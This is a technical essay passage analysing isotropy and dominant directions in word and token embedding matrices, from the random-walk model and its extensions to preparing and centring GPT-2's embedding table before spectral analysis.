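The partition function is harder to judge, because random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular to any given direction. The average vector μ multiplies the partition function for a discourse vector c by exp(⟨μ, c⟩). The discourse vectors in the test had length 4/2.27, or 1.76, so for a random direction ⟨μ, c⟩ has a standard deviation of 1.76 × 0.70 / √300, or 0.07. The partition function therefore typically changes by about 7%. On its own, this effect would put about 84% of the values between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average, which fits the published result.

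If the discourse vector points along the average vector, ⟨μ, c⟩ is 1.23 and the factor is 3.4. If it points the opposite way, the factor is 0.29, so reversing the discourse vector would change the partition function roughly twelvefold. A sample of 1,000 random directions almost certainly contains none close to either of these two.

The 7% spread is about 80 times what the prior predicts. With discourse vectors of this length, a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the formula from the previous section gives a relative deviation of 0.09%. The short discourse vectors also made the test easier to pass. If they had been long enough to give the scores a standard deviation of 1, the average vector alone would have changed the partition function by about 30% in a typical random direction.

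The table collects these calculations, all of which use the uncentred vectors.

| Quantity | Random-walk vectors | Gaussian table of the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Length of average vector / typical length | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Quadratic mean / smallest singular value | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Largest singular value / quadratic mean | at least 5.3 | 1.07 |
| Largest / smallest singular value | at least 17 | 1.14 |
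| Typical change in partition function, random directions | about 7% | 0.09% |

The early test on 1,000 words had a different weakness in that it divided every result by the average result. If each random-walk vector had the average vector as one component and spread the rest of its length evenly over the other directions, the measured variation would be about 3.5 times the isotropic value for every word. Dividing by the average would hide this completely.

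Random directions are the right test of the lemma from Arora and colleagues, because it covers only *almost all* discourse vectors. But real topics may not be spread as evenly as the model assumes. The model's estimate of the current topic points along the sum of the nearby word vectors, which all tend to share the average vector as a component. For ten words drawn at random from the vocabulary, the sum would typically have a cosine of about 0.7 with the average vector, and at that cosine the partition function is more than twice its usual size. The cosine could be higher or lower for running text, which uses common words far more often than a random draw does, but topics estimated from text are unlikely to be spread evenly.

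### The isotropy score

Mu and Viswanath proposed a score that looks for the directions in which the partition function is most extreme:

I(E) = min Z(c) / max Z(c),

where c ranges over all vectors of length 1. A score of 1 means that the partition function is the same in every direction, and a score near 0 means that it varies enormously. Since nobody can check infinitely many directions, they estimated the score using only the eigenvectors of EᵀE, which are the table's principal directions before centring. The score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe after they removed the average vector and the top few directions.

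Expanding the exponentials shows why removal has this effect:

Z(c) = V + V⟨μ, c⟩ + ½ cᵀEᵀE c + …

Centring makes the second term zero. The third term is the same for every c if all the singular values are equal, and removing the largest ones leaves values that are closer to equal.

The score is a reasonable measure of how constant the partition function is, but it has serious faults as a measure of isotropy. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated these faults on artificial data in *IsoScore*. Isotropy depends only on the covariance matrix, so moving all the points by the same amount, or rescaling them, should make no difference. The score changed in both cases. It also changed when they rotated the data, from 0.445 to 0.673 in one example, because the estimate checks so few directions.

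Their replacement, IsoScore, uses only the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. Their procedure has several steps, but it simplifies to

k = (Σλ)² / Σλ², IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1),

where k is roughly the number of directions that the data use evenly. If all d eigenvalues are equal, k is d and the score is 1. If only one is above zero, k is 1 and the score is 0.

The covariance eigenvalues of the toy table of fruit and computing words are 9, 1 and 1, which give a k of 121/83, or about 1.46, and an IsoScore of 0.23.

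| Version of the toy table | Isotropy score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before centring | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| After centring | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| After centring, every entry divided by 10 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

All three versions have the same dominant direction, with nine times the variance of the other directions, but their isotropy scores range from almost 0 to almost 1. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, because an eigenvector can point either way along its line. Reversing the eigenvector that lies along the average vector changes the score before centring from 0.007 to 0.001.

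These faults limit what we can conclude from Mu and Viswanath's scores. Their GloVe vectors were about four times as long as their word2vec vectors, which by itself would push the GloVe score down. Some of the improvement after removal must come from centring alone, and the published scores do not separate that part from the rest. The singular values of the centred tables are much better evidence for dominant directions. The score is still used. *SemPA* (2026), for example, applies it to sentence vectors with the same eigenvector estimate, although *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) had repeated the warning that the average vector heavily influences the score.

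### Removing the dominant directions

Mu and Viswanath's removal method has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word vector.
2. Find the principal directions of the centred table.
3. Subtract from each vector its components along the top D directions.

They suggest setting D to about d/100, so a table with 300 columns loses three directions, fewer than the ten or so that stand out. In the toy table, removing one direction would erase the difference between fruit and computing words. The method can help only if the dominant directions contain little information that the user needs.

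Mu and Viswanath reported uneven improvements on tests of word similarity, concept categorisation, sentence similarity and text classification. On a set of rare words, the correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings rose from about 0.46 to 0.52, while the correlation for word2vec rose by less than 0.01.

In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) later found a similar difference between the two on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They multiplied the correlations by 100.

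| Treatment | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Ordinary centring | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| Mu and Viswanath's removal method | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Centring weighted by word frequency | 52.25 | 58.84 |

Ordinary centring slightly lowered both scores, so GloVe's gain of eight points came from removing the top directions. For word2vec, removing them only offset the loss from centring.

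The last row comes from Yokoi and colleagues' own proposal, which is to weight each word in the average in proportion to its frequency. An ordinary average gives a rare word like *scintillation* the same weight as *the*. For GloVe, frequency weighting brought most of the benefit of removing directions. "Isotropic" therefore has two senses, depending on whether one weights the words by frequency. The unweighted sense is the relevant one for testing the random-walk model, because the partition function includes each word exactly once.

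Better benchmark scores are weak evidence about isotropy. Raunak and colleagues found that the same removal method lowered performance on sentence classification and machine translation, and concluded that it mainly helps with similarity tasks. Similarity tests depend on cosines, and a large component shared by all the vectors raises every cosine, whatever the words mean. A trained classifier can learn to ignore such a component, or to use it if it is informative.

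Mu and Viswanath kept the random-walk model but revised its theorem so that the word vectors could have a nonzero average and a few dominant directions.

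## Extending the model to allow dominant directions

Since 2015, Arora and colleagues, among others, have changed the random-walk model in several ways, three of which are relevant to dominant directions. One alters the word vectors, another lets topics vary more in some directions than in others, and the third adds a topic that every sentence shares.

### Dominant components in the word vectors

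Mu and Viswanath's revision replaces only the prior on the word vectors. Every word vector now has three parts:

v_w = μ + α₁(w)u₁ + … + α_D(w)u_D + ṽ_w.

Here μ is the average vector, u₁ to u_D are D fixed orthogonal directions, and ṽ_w is an isotropic remainder like the vectors of the original model. The coefficient α_i(w) gives word w's position along u_i and is at most A in absolute value. Centring removes μ and leaves E = S + N, where S contains the dominant components and has rank D, and N contains the isotropic remainders.

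Their Theorem A.1 states that PMI(w, w′) still tends to ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩/d for a large vocabulary, provided DA² is small compared with d. They estimate that DA² is about 40 in their data, where d is 300.

The condition matters because the derivation of the PMI formula requires a nearly constant partition function. If the coefficients average zero and are independent of each other and of the remainder, the dominant components multiply the partition function by at most exp(A²q/2), where q is the squared length of the part of the discourse vector that lies in the D directions. For a random discourse vector of length 1, q is about D/d, so the factor is at most about exp(DA²/(2d)). With D = 40, d = 300 and A = 1, this is 1.07.

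Ten components with A = 2, for example, would give a DA² of 40. If the remainder has variance 1 in every direction, the variance along each of the ten could be as high as 5, making each singular value up to 2.2 times that of the bulk. A spectrum with clear outliers is therefore compatible with the PMI formula, but only because discourse vectors are still spread evenly over all directions. For a discourse vector pointing along u₁, coefficients of ±2 would multiply the partition function by 3.8.

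The average vector is a bigger problem than the dominant components. Adding the same vector μ to every word vector multiplies both exp(⟨v_w, c⟩) and the partition function by exp(⟨μ, c⟩), so the probabilities don't change. The PMI in text generated by the model therefore doesn't depend on μ, but the inner product between word vectors does. In the random-walk vectors, the average vector is 0.31 times as long as a typical one. At the model's scale, where typical vectors have length √d, this adds 0.31², or about 0.1, to the predicted PMI of every pair. Unrelated words should have a PMI within about 0.06 of zero, so the error is larger than the PMI itself. The revised condition therefore requires the mean to be short relative to a typical vector, and a ratio of 0.31 is arguably too large.

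Mu and Viswanath also compared the spectrum below the top directions with that of a Gaussian matrix and judged the two similar, although the resemblance is loose. An isotropic remainder is a convenient assumption for the theorem, but Raunak and colleagues' GloVe figures don't support it, because the middle directions vary much more than the bottom ones.

This version also does not explain where the dominant components come from, because D and A are inputs. Setting D to zero gives back the original model, and nothing in the theorem implies that there should be ten dominant directions rather than none.

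### Letting some topics vary more than others

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) modifies the random walk to study words with several meanings, such as *tie*. It draws the discourse vector from a normal distribution instead of fixing its length at 1. The distribution has mean zero and covariance Σ, a d × d matrix that describes how much topics vary in each direction. For instance, text might vary a great deal along a direction that separates sport from politics and very little along another. A single discourse vector generates all n words in a window.

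Letting topics vary more in some directions than others appears to give word vectors dominant directions, because only the inner product ⟨v_w, c⟩ affects which words appear. Suppose topics in two dimensions have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A word at (1, 1) and a topic at (3, 1) have an inner product of 4. Dividing the first coordinate of every topic by 3 and multiplying the first coordinate of every word by 3 moves this topic to (1, 1) and this word to (3, 1), and their inner product is still 4. The same holds for every other pair, so no probability changes. Topics now vary equally in both directions, but word vectors that were isotropic before have nine times as much variance along the first axis as along the second.

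In general, replacing c by Σ^(−1/2)c and v_w by Σ^(1/2)v_w moves all the inequality between directions from the topics into the words. We cannot tell from the text alone which description is right, so the word matrix has no definite spectrum until a further assumption fixes the coordinates.

The paper fixes them through the partition function, which it takes to be

Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²).

This depends on the length of c but not its direction, which requires the word vectors to be roughly isotropic. Under the original prior, it corresponds to a scale of s = √2 for every word. In the rescaled coordinates of the example, the same partition function is proportional to exp(9c₁² + c₂²), which is far larger when c points along the first axis. Arora and colleagues remark that their assumption makes the topic covariance identifiable, meaning that data could in principle determine it.

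Training does not recover these isotropic vectors directly, however. Two words in the same window contribute two partition functions, so their joint probability is the average over c of

exp(⟨v_w + v_w′, c⟩ − 2‖c‖²) / Z².

The normal distribution of c supplies another factor, exp(−½cᵀΣ⁻¹c). Together the quadratic terms make −½cᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + 4I)c, where I is the identity matrix, and working out the average gives

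log p(w, w′) = ½‖v̂_w + v̂_w′‖² + constant, with v̂_w = (Σ⁻¹ + 4I)^(−1/2) v_w.

According to the paper, the vectors v̂_w are the ones that GloVe and word2vec find. (For a single word, 2I replaces 4I. The squared lengths therefore no longer cancel in PMI, and each word keeps a term of its own, which GloVe's biases can absorb.)

Along a direction in which topics have variance λ, the trained vectors have variance proportional to λ/(1 + 4λ). The ratio of the trained vectors' variances along two directions therefore depends on the size of the topic variances as well as on their ratio. In the table, topics always have nine times as much variance along the first axis as along the second.

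| Topic variances | Ratio of word-vector variances | Ratio of singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90 and 10 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Most of the inequality carries over to the trained vectors if topics stay close to the origin, but almost none does if they range widely. This is because, with this partition function, a word is most probable when the discourse vector equals half the word's own vector. When topics range widely, the words in a window practically determine where the topic is, and it hardly matters how common that kind of topic is in general.

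Arora and colleagues report the second situation. They found that Σ⁻¹ is small, which makes (Σ⁻¹ + 4I)^(−1/2) close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Taken at face value, this means the Gaussian walk predicts nearly isotropic trained vectors, which conflicts with the measurements.

There are two reasons to doubt that reading. One comes from another experiment in the same paper. The model implies that a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of its contexts. Along a direction with topic variance λ, the transformation multiplies by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ). For windows of 20 words, if every λ is at least 1, these factors all lie between 1 and 1.46, and such a transformation can turn a vector by at most about 11 degrees. The experiment fitted the transformation on two thirds of the words and tested it on the rest. The average contexts had a cosine of about 0.58 with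 the GloVe vectors beforehand and 0.94 to 0.96 afterwards, which is a change from about 55 degrees to 20 or less. If the model is right, then, some of the topic variances must be well below 1. (The fitted transformation may also be compensating for ways in which the model is wrong.)

The other doubt is whether the formula for the partition function Z_c still holds. It can hold only while ‖c‖² is below roughly log V, because beyond that a handful of high-scoring words dominate the sum. For 68,430 words log V is about 11, but with 300 topic variances of 1, ‖c‖² averages 300. Bringing that average below 11 requires an average λ below 0.04, and at that size most of the inequality between typical directions passes into the word vectors.

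The Gaussian walk seems to give dominant directions in the range where its approximations are trustworthy. It also suggests what they should contain. The fitted transformation shrinks some directions relative to others, and in the model the shrunk directions are those in which topics vary most. The words nearest to the most strongly shrunk direction include *with*, *as* and *the*. This agrees, though only qualitatively, with the finding that the top directions of trained vectors separate common words from rare ones.

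### A topic shared by every sentence

Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, wanted a better vector for a whole sentence than the plain average of its word vectors. They held the topic c_s fixed throughout a sentence and gave words two ways to appear regardless of topic:

Pr(w | c_s) = αp(w) + (1 − α) exp(⟨c̃_s, v_w⟩) / Z, with c̃_s = βc₀ + (1 − β)c_s.

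The term αp(w) produces words at random, in proportion to their overall frequency. The common discourse vector c₀ is the same for every sentence and is orthogonal to c_s. It makes words like *and* more probable whatever the sentence is about.

If the log-probability of the sentence is approximated by a linear function, the best estimate of c̃_s is a weighted average of the word vectors. The weight of a word w is a/(a + p(w)), with a = (1 − α)/(αZ). If a is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of the text has a weight of 0.02, and a word that occurs once in a million has a weight of almost 1.

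Every estimate contains the same component βc₀, so sentence vectors share a direction, which stands out even when β is small. With β = 0.2, d = 300 and sentence topics of length 1 spread evenly over the remaining directions, the average squared component along c₀ is 0.04. Along any direction perpendicular to c₀ it is 0.64/299, or about 0.002, which is about 19 times smaller. The method therefore takes the first singular vector of a table of sentence vectors as c₀ and subtracts each sentence's component along it. In SICK, a collection of sentence pairs, the words nearest to this direction include *just*, *when*, *even* and *but*.

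On similarity tests with GloVe vectors, the weighting alone improved on the plain average by about 5%. Removing the shared direction alone gave a 10% improvement, and doing both gave 13%.

Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2019), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, accept that the method works but dispute its derivation. They argue that the best values of a require α to be within about a hundred-millionth of 1, so that the model almost completely ignores the topic. They get this result by mistakenly dividing by Z instead of multiplying. The definition of a gives (1 − α)/α = aZ, and Z is at least the vocabulary size V. With a = 0.0001 and a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the ratio is at least 10 and α is at most about 0.09, so the topic term gets most of the weight. They also object, correctly, that the derivation applies a linear approximation to vectors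 of length 1, although the approximation is accurate only when c̃_s is close to zero.

This extension does not give the word matrix a dominant direction. If the word vectors are isotropic with scale s, the words drawn under c̃_s have an average vector of about s²c̃_s, because the model gives higher probability to words that point the same way as c̃_s. This selection of words gives sentence averages the shared component s²βc₀ even when the vocabulary has no preferred direction. Arora and colleagues write that the word embeddings are "actually the same" as in the earlier model, and they again assume that the embeddings are spread roughly evenly so that they can treat Z as constant.

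Sentence averages also weight words by how often they occur, as the averages of Yokoi and colleagues do, while the table counts each word once. The hundred most common words make up around half of ordinary English text but only 0.15% of the table's 68,430 rows. A direction that common words share can therefore dominate sentence averages but have little effect on the spectrum of E.

In the model, c₀ is a constant part of every sentence vector, so it is also part of their mean, and centring would remove it. The 2017 method finds c₀ only because it computes the singular vector without centring.

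However, a footnote in the 2017 paper gives the history in the opposite order. Arora and colleagues first noticed a large common component in trained word vectors, and this inspired the model. Training could produce this component. Suppose text follows the 2017 model with α = 0, but the analyst fits the original squared-norm formula. The true log p(w, w′) then contains an additional term, β⟨c₀, v_w + v_w′⟩. Adding one vector m to every word vector adds 2⟨m, v_w + v_w′⟩/d to the formula, which matches the missing term exactly if m = βdc₀/2. For d = 300 and β = 0.04, m has length 6, about a third of the length of a typical word vector, which is close to the ratio measured in the random-walk vectors. The common discourse vector may help explain why trained tables have a sizeable average vector, but it does not explain the directions that still dominate after centring.

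Ethayarajh (2018), in *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, replaces c₀ with several common discourse vectors. He uses five in practice because he found that further ones account for little more of the variation between sentences. This looks closer to a spectrum with several outliers, but he still estimates the vectors from sentence averages and still assumes that word vectors are spread evenly. His model also adds the five vectors together with fixed weights, which gives a single vector, so the model as written still produces only one shared direction. He acknowledges that the weights should differ from word to word.

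### Which versions predict dominant directions

| Version | Dominant directions in the centred word matrix |
|---|---|
| Original random-walk model | Ruled out by the Gaussian prior |
| Mu and Viswanath's revised condition | Tolerated, up to a limit on DA² |
| Gaussian walk | Predicted if topics vary unequally and stay close to the origin |
| Common discourse vector | Not predicted; sentence averages share a direction |

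Only the Gaussian walk derives dominant directions from something other than the word vectors themselves. Its prediction depends on Σ, which is a free parameter, so the model does not determine how many directions should stand out or by how much. But it does predict something testable, that the dominant directions of the word matrix should be the ones along which the topics of real text vary most. Mu and Viswanath's condition would hold whether or not this were true.

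## Preparing GPT-2's embedding matrix and removing its mean

In the smallest GPT-2, the mean of all 50,257 token vectors is about half as long as a typical token vector. Unless an analyst subtracts this mean, the spectrum starts with one very large singular value. Centring matters most, but the spectrum also depends on which embedding table the analyst loads, how they weight each token, whether they normalise the rows to unit length, and how they handle tokens that almost never appeared in training.

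### Choosing the table

GPT-2 uses the same token table for input and output, so there is only one to analyse, but it is easy to confuse with the internal vectors that many papers on "GPT-2 embeddings" study. The model computes those vectors for each token in a text, and they depend on the surrounding words. Rudman and colleagues ran GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and found a mean internal vector with entries between −32 and 198. The mean of the token table has length 2.05, so none of its entries can exceed 2.05 in absolute value.

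Software can also change the table while loading it. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, has functions that merge the scaling factors of the model's normalisation steps into neighbouring weights, which stretches some columns more than others. Another function centres the weights that feed into the model's internal state, but it subtracts from each token vector the average of that vector's own 768 entries rather than the average token vector. After such processing, the input and output tables no longer match.

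Lopardo and colleagues compared the vectors in the untied OLMo-1B, which has separate input and output tables, with their random starting values. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine was 0.87 for the input table and 0.56 for the output table. An input table at that stage is still largely random, so its bulk would resemble noise whatever the model had learned. This should be less of a problem for a tied table, because the output side also updates it. In a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient (the signal used to adjust the numbers during training) in the first 1,000 steps.

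The stage of training matters for output tables too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tracked the singular values of the Pythia models' output tables through training in *Why do small language models underperform?* In the models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the singular values became more and more equal, until one abruptly rose far above the others. The tables were not centred, so a growing mean vector could have produced at least part of the spike.

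### How large the mean is

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) measured the isotropy of the token embedding matrices of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa in *Too Much in Common*. BERT and RoBERTa are two families of models trained to fill in missing words. The paper uses Mu and Viswanath's isotropy score, which divides the smallest value of the partition function by the largest over a set of test directions. The "Mean only" column in the table is a calculation explained below.

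| Model | Average length of a vector | Length of the mean vector | Score, uncentred | Mean only | Score, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| BERT-base, cased | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| BERT-large, cased | 1.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.65 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
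| RoBERTa-large | 4.36 | 2.53 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.96 | 2.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.68 | 2.04 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The mean vector μ almost completely determines the uncentred score. The mean multiplies the partition function by exp(‖μ‖) for a test vector of length 1 pointing along μ, and has no effect for test vectors perpendicular to μ. The score should therefore be close to exp(−‖μ‖), the value in the "Mean only" column.

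GPT-2 medium is the exception, and one of its published figures is probably wrong, because a mean of length 2.04 is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.52. The score is more likely to be the mistake. Centring improved GPT-2 medium's word similarities, measured by inner products, even more than GPT-2 small's, as one would expect if GPT-2 medium's mean is large.

The effect on GPT-2 small's spectrum follows from the same figures. The lower limit used earlier for the random-walk vectors, the length of the mean times √V, puts the largest singular value of the uncentred table at no less than

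2.05 × √50,257 ≈ 460.

A typical row has a squared length of about 3.96², or 15.7, of which the mean accounts for 2.05², or 4.2. If the remaining 11.5 were noise spread equally over 768 directions, each direction would have a variance of 0.015, and the singular values would be near √(50,257 × 0.015), or 27. The mean therefore produces a singular value about 17 times as large as the noise level. On a plot scaled to fit that value, the rest of such a spectrum would lie at about 6% of the height, and any gap between the dominant directions and the bulk would be hard to see.

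### Why the mean is there

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found that nearly every pair of word vectors in a translation model with tied embedding tables had a positive cosine similarity. A two-dimensional plot showed the words crowded into a narrow cone. They traced this to rare words.

The model scores each word by taking the inner product of its final state with that word's vector. Training moves the correct word's vector towards the final state and all the others away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so training pushes its vector away from nearly every final state. Gao and colleagues first considered a word that never occurs. They proved that if some direction has a negative inner product with every final state, the best position for that word's vector is infinitely far out along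 such a direction. Such a direction exists exactly when all the final states lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. They argue that the normalisation step before the output makes this very likely.

For a word that occurs in a small fraction ε of sentences, they proved that the best position is close to the one it would have if those sentences did not count. The squared distance between the two positions is at most

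4εB / (α − ε(α + β)).

Here α is the minimum curvature of the loss on sentences without the word, while B and β limit the size and downward curvature of the loss on sentences with it. The bound goes to zero as ε does. Almost every sentence that lacks one rare word also lacks another, so the vectors of rare words should end up close together.

These proofs hold every other parameter fixed at a well-trained value. Biś and colleagues objected that real training also changes the final states, so the direction of the push keeps changing. But at any one step, all the incorrect words are pushed in the same direction, and Biś and colleagues argue that these pushes add up to a drift of the whole vocabulary. The drift is largest for rare words.

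They also reinterpreted the cone as a sphere moved away from the origin. Points on a sphere centred at the origin have roughly equal singular values. Moving the sphere makes one value much larger than the others and makes a plot of the uncentred points look like a cone, although the sphere keeps its shape. In GPT-2 small, the mean is about 0.52 times as long as a typical vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.52², or 0.27, between two tokens. This corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, so the cone is not narrow.

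BERT's vocabulary has 994 reserved tokens that never appeared in training, so training could only push them away from the final states. Their average cosine was 0.63 with a group of rare tokens and 0.27 with a group of frequent ones, as both accounts would predict. Centring distinguishes the two accounts better. If the vectors had collapsed into a thin cone, subtracting the mean would leave a thin shape, but the large rise in the scores suggests that most of the distortion was a shift.

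As a remedy, Gao and colleagues penalised the average cosine between all pairs of word vectors. Biś and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to rescaling every vector to length 1 and penalising the squared length of their mean. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty is not enough to prevent degeneration.

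### The optimiser's part in the drift

The shared push cannot explain the drift by itself because, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) pointed out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, the pushes and the pull cancel. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the gradient pulls that token's vector towards h with strength 0.8. It pushes every other token's vector away with a strength equal to that token's probability, and these probabilities also add up to 0.8. Plain gradient descent applies the same learning rate to every token, so the output side of training leaves the mean unchanged.

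Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks this balance. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token 100 times rarer than another has its updates magnified about ten times as much. Rare tokens are mostly pushed away from h, so magnifying their updates makes the pushes outweigh the pulls, and the mean moves.

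To test this, they trained models with GPT-2's architecture and tokens, changing only the optimiser for the embedding matrix. Coupled Adam, their proposed fix, uses one running average for the whole vocabulary. The table gives the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of a token vector, for models with 125 million parameters.

| Training text | Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
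|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20 billion tokens | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the drift in these models. At 20 billion tokens, the mean vector under Adam had a length of 2.14, close to the 2.05 in OpenAI's table. The model trained with Coupled Adam, which removed this mean vector, predicted text slightly better.

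Some drift remained in larger models trained with Coupled Adam. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.41 under Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remaining drift, because the cancellation applies only to gradients from the output side, but they did not test this. Drift can also occur without tying. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, found large mean vectors in untied models trained at high learning rates.

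Their paper also shows why training does so little to stop the drift. As in the random-walk model, adding μ to every vector shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The mean can grow without affecting the loss until the scores become so large that rounding errors matter. For example, if one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, rounding the first score down to 128 cuts its probability from 14% to 9%. Subtracting the mean after every training step prevented the resulting instability in their small models (16 to 221 million parameters).

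Centring GPT-2's embedding matrix does not affect predictions when the matrix is used at the output. At the input, however, the first layer receives the uncentred vectors and could use the mean. An analyst can safely centre a copy of the matrix to study its spectrum, but putting the centred matrix back into the model would change how it runs.

### What a high score after centring means

GPT-2 small's score of 0.91 does not support Biś and colleagues' description of most of the centred tables as nearly perfectly isotropic. The score uses test vectors of length 1, and GPT-2's centred vectors have a typical standard deviation of only about 0.12 along any one direction. The exponentials in the partition function therefore stay close to 1, which keeps the score high even if some directions vary much more than others.

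It is possible to work backwards from the score. For a centred table, the partition function in a direction with variance λ is about V(1 + λ/2), ignoring higher-order terms. The score is then roughly

(1 + λ_min/2) / (1 + λ_max/2).

The published score of 0.91 requires a λ_max of about 0.2, which is 13 times the average variance of 0.015. The corresponding singular value is √(50,257 × 0.2), or about 100, compared with 27 for equal-variance noise. Pure noise with the same total variance would score about 0.996, so the published score is evidence of at least one dominant direction in the centred table.

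Biś and colleagues then used Mu and Viswanath's method to remove eight directions from GPT-2 small's table, and the score rose to 0.969. By the same calculation, the largest remaining variance is about 0.064 and its singular value is about 57, still twice the noise level. These estimates are rough because they ignore any skew in the tokens' positions, but they suggest that more than eight directions stand out from the noise. Test vectors ten times as long would bring the centred table's score close to zero.

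The same is true, without any approximation, of the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with gradient descent. Their means were almost zero and their scores were 0.98 or 0.99, yet the smallest singular value was between 7% and 16% of the largest. For equal-variance noise in a table of this shape, it would be about 78%.

Word-similarity tests also suggest that something remains in the embeddings after centring. Biś and colleagues compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings on four standard collections of word pairs, leaving out words that the models split into several tokens. The figures are average correlations, multiplied by 100.

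| Treatment | GPT-2 small, cosine | GPT-2 small, inner product | RoBERTa-large, cosine | RoBERTa-large, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.71 | 59.45 | 61.29 | 44.79 |
| Centring | 64.95 | 66.04 | 64.09 | 63.78 |
| Centring scaled to each vector's length | 66.57 | 67.32 | 65.49 | 64.16 |
| Centring and removing top directions | 67.85 | 67.67 | 64.38 | 65.17 |

For GPT-2 small, centring hardly affected the cosines but raised the inner-product score by 6.6 points. Removing eight more directions added 2.9 points to the cosine score, so those directions seem to carry variation that has little to do with similarity of meaning. Centring alone slightly lowered both scores for the cased BERT models, whose mean vectors were already fairly short.

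### Weighting, rescaling and odd tokens

Yokoi and colleagues apply their frequency weighting to the whole spectrum as well as the average. After subtracting the weighted average, they multiply each row by the square root of the token's frequency and compute the singular values of the result. This weighting makes sense when the aim is to make the vectors more useful. Across a range of treated and untreated word vectors, their frequency-weighted measure of symmetry had a correlation of 0.83 with performance on a sentence-similarity test, compared with 0.04 for the average cosine.

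However, weighting makes a comparison with random noise much harder, because a few rows come to dominate the table. Biś and colleagues found that 85 of BERT's tokens make up half of a corpus of news articles. One measure of this concentration is the effective number of rows, 1/Σp², where p is each word's share of the text. In Yokoi and colleagues' counts, *the* makes up 5.89% of the text, which alone brings the effective number below 288. A table with fewer effective rows than its 768 columns no longer resembles the tall table of independent rows that noise theory applies to, so each token should count once when testing the low-rank-plus-noise claim.

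Rescaling every row to length 1 gives all tokens equal influence on the spectrum and removes the spread that unequal lengths add to the noise band, but it also discards whatever information the lengths carry. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models trained with Adam, frequent tokens had shorter vectors, so rare tokens contribute more to the spectrum without rescaling. Rescaling a centred matrix generally gives it a new mean, which the analyst then has to subtract. The scaled centring in the table above avoids this by averaging the length-1 vectors and subtracting from each original vector that average multiplied by the vector's length.

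Finally, some rows may not represent anything the model learned. GPT-2's vocabulary includes fragments of characters and strings such as *BuyableInstoreAndOnline*, which come from web pages that were probably rare in the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting such under-trained tokens automatically. Retrained versions of GPT-2 often also have padding rows. Stollenwerk and colleagues use a table with 50,304 rows for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so 47 rows correspond to no token.

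Rows like these can create a dominant direction if they cluster together. Suppose 100 tokens have nearly identical vectors at a distance of 3.4 from the mean, a typical distance for GPT-2 small. The largest singular value would then be at least √100 × 3.4, or 34, which is above the band that equal-variance noise would fill. Such a direction is a real feature of the table but contains no information about language. Dropping the suspect rows and recomputing the spectrum would show whether any outlier depends on them.

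### Preparation checklist

1. Load the original token table, without any folding or centring by the software, and check that it has 50,257 rows and 768 columns.
2. Confirm that the input and output tables are identical. If the model has separate tables, analyse each one and record the training checkpoint.
3. Compute the average length of the rows and the length of the mean vector. For GPT-2 small these should be about 3.96 and 2.05.
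4. Subtract the mean, counting each token once. The sum of the squared singular values should fall by 50,257 × 2.05², or about 211,000.
5. Keep the original row lengths for the main analysis. Repeat it with rows rescaled to length 1, and centre again after rescaling.
6. Remove padding rows before computing the mean. Keep the other odd tokens at first, then drop them and see which outliers survive.
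7. Save the full list of singular values, both before and after centring, rather than a single isotropy score.

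## Comparing GPT-2's spectrum with pure noise

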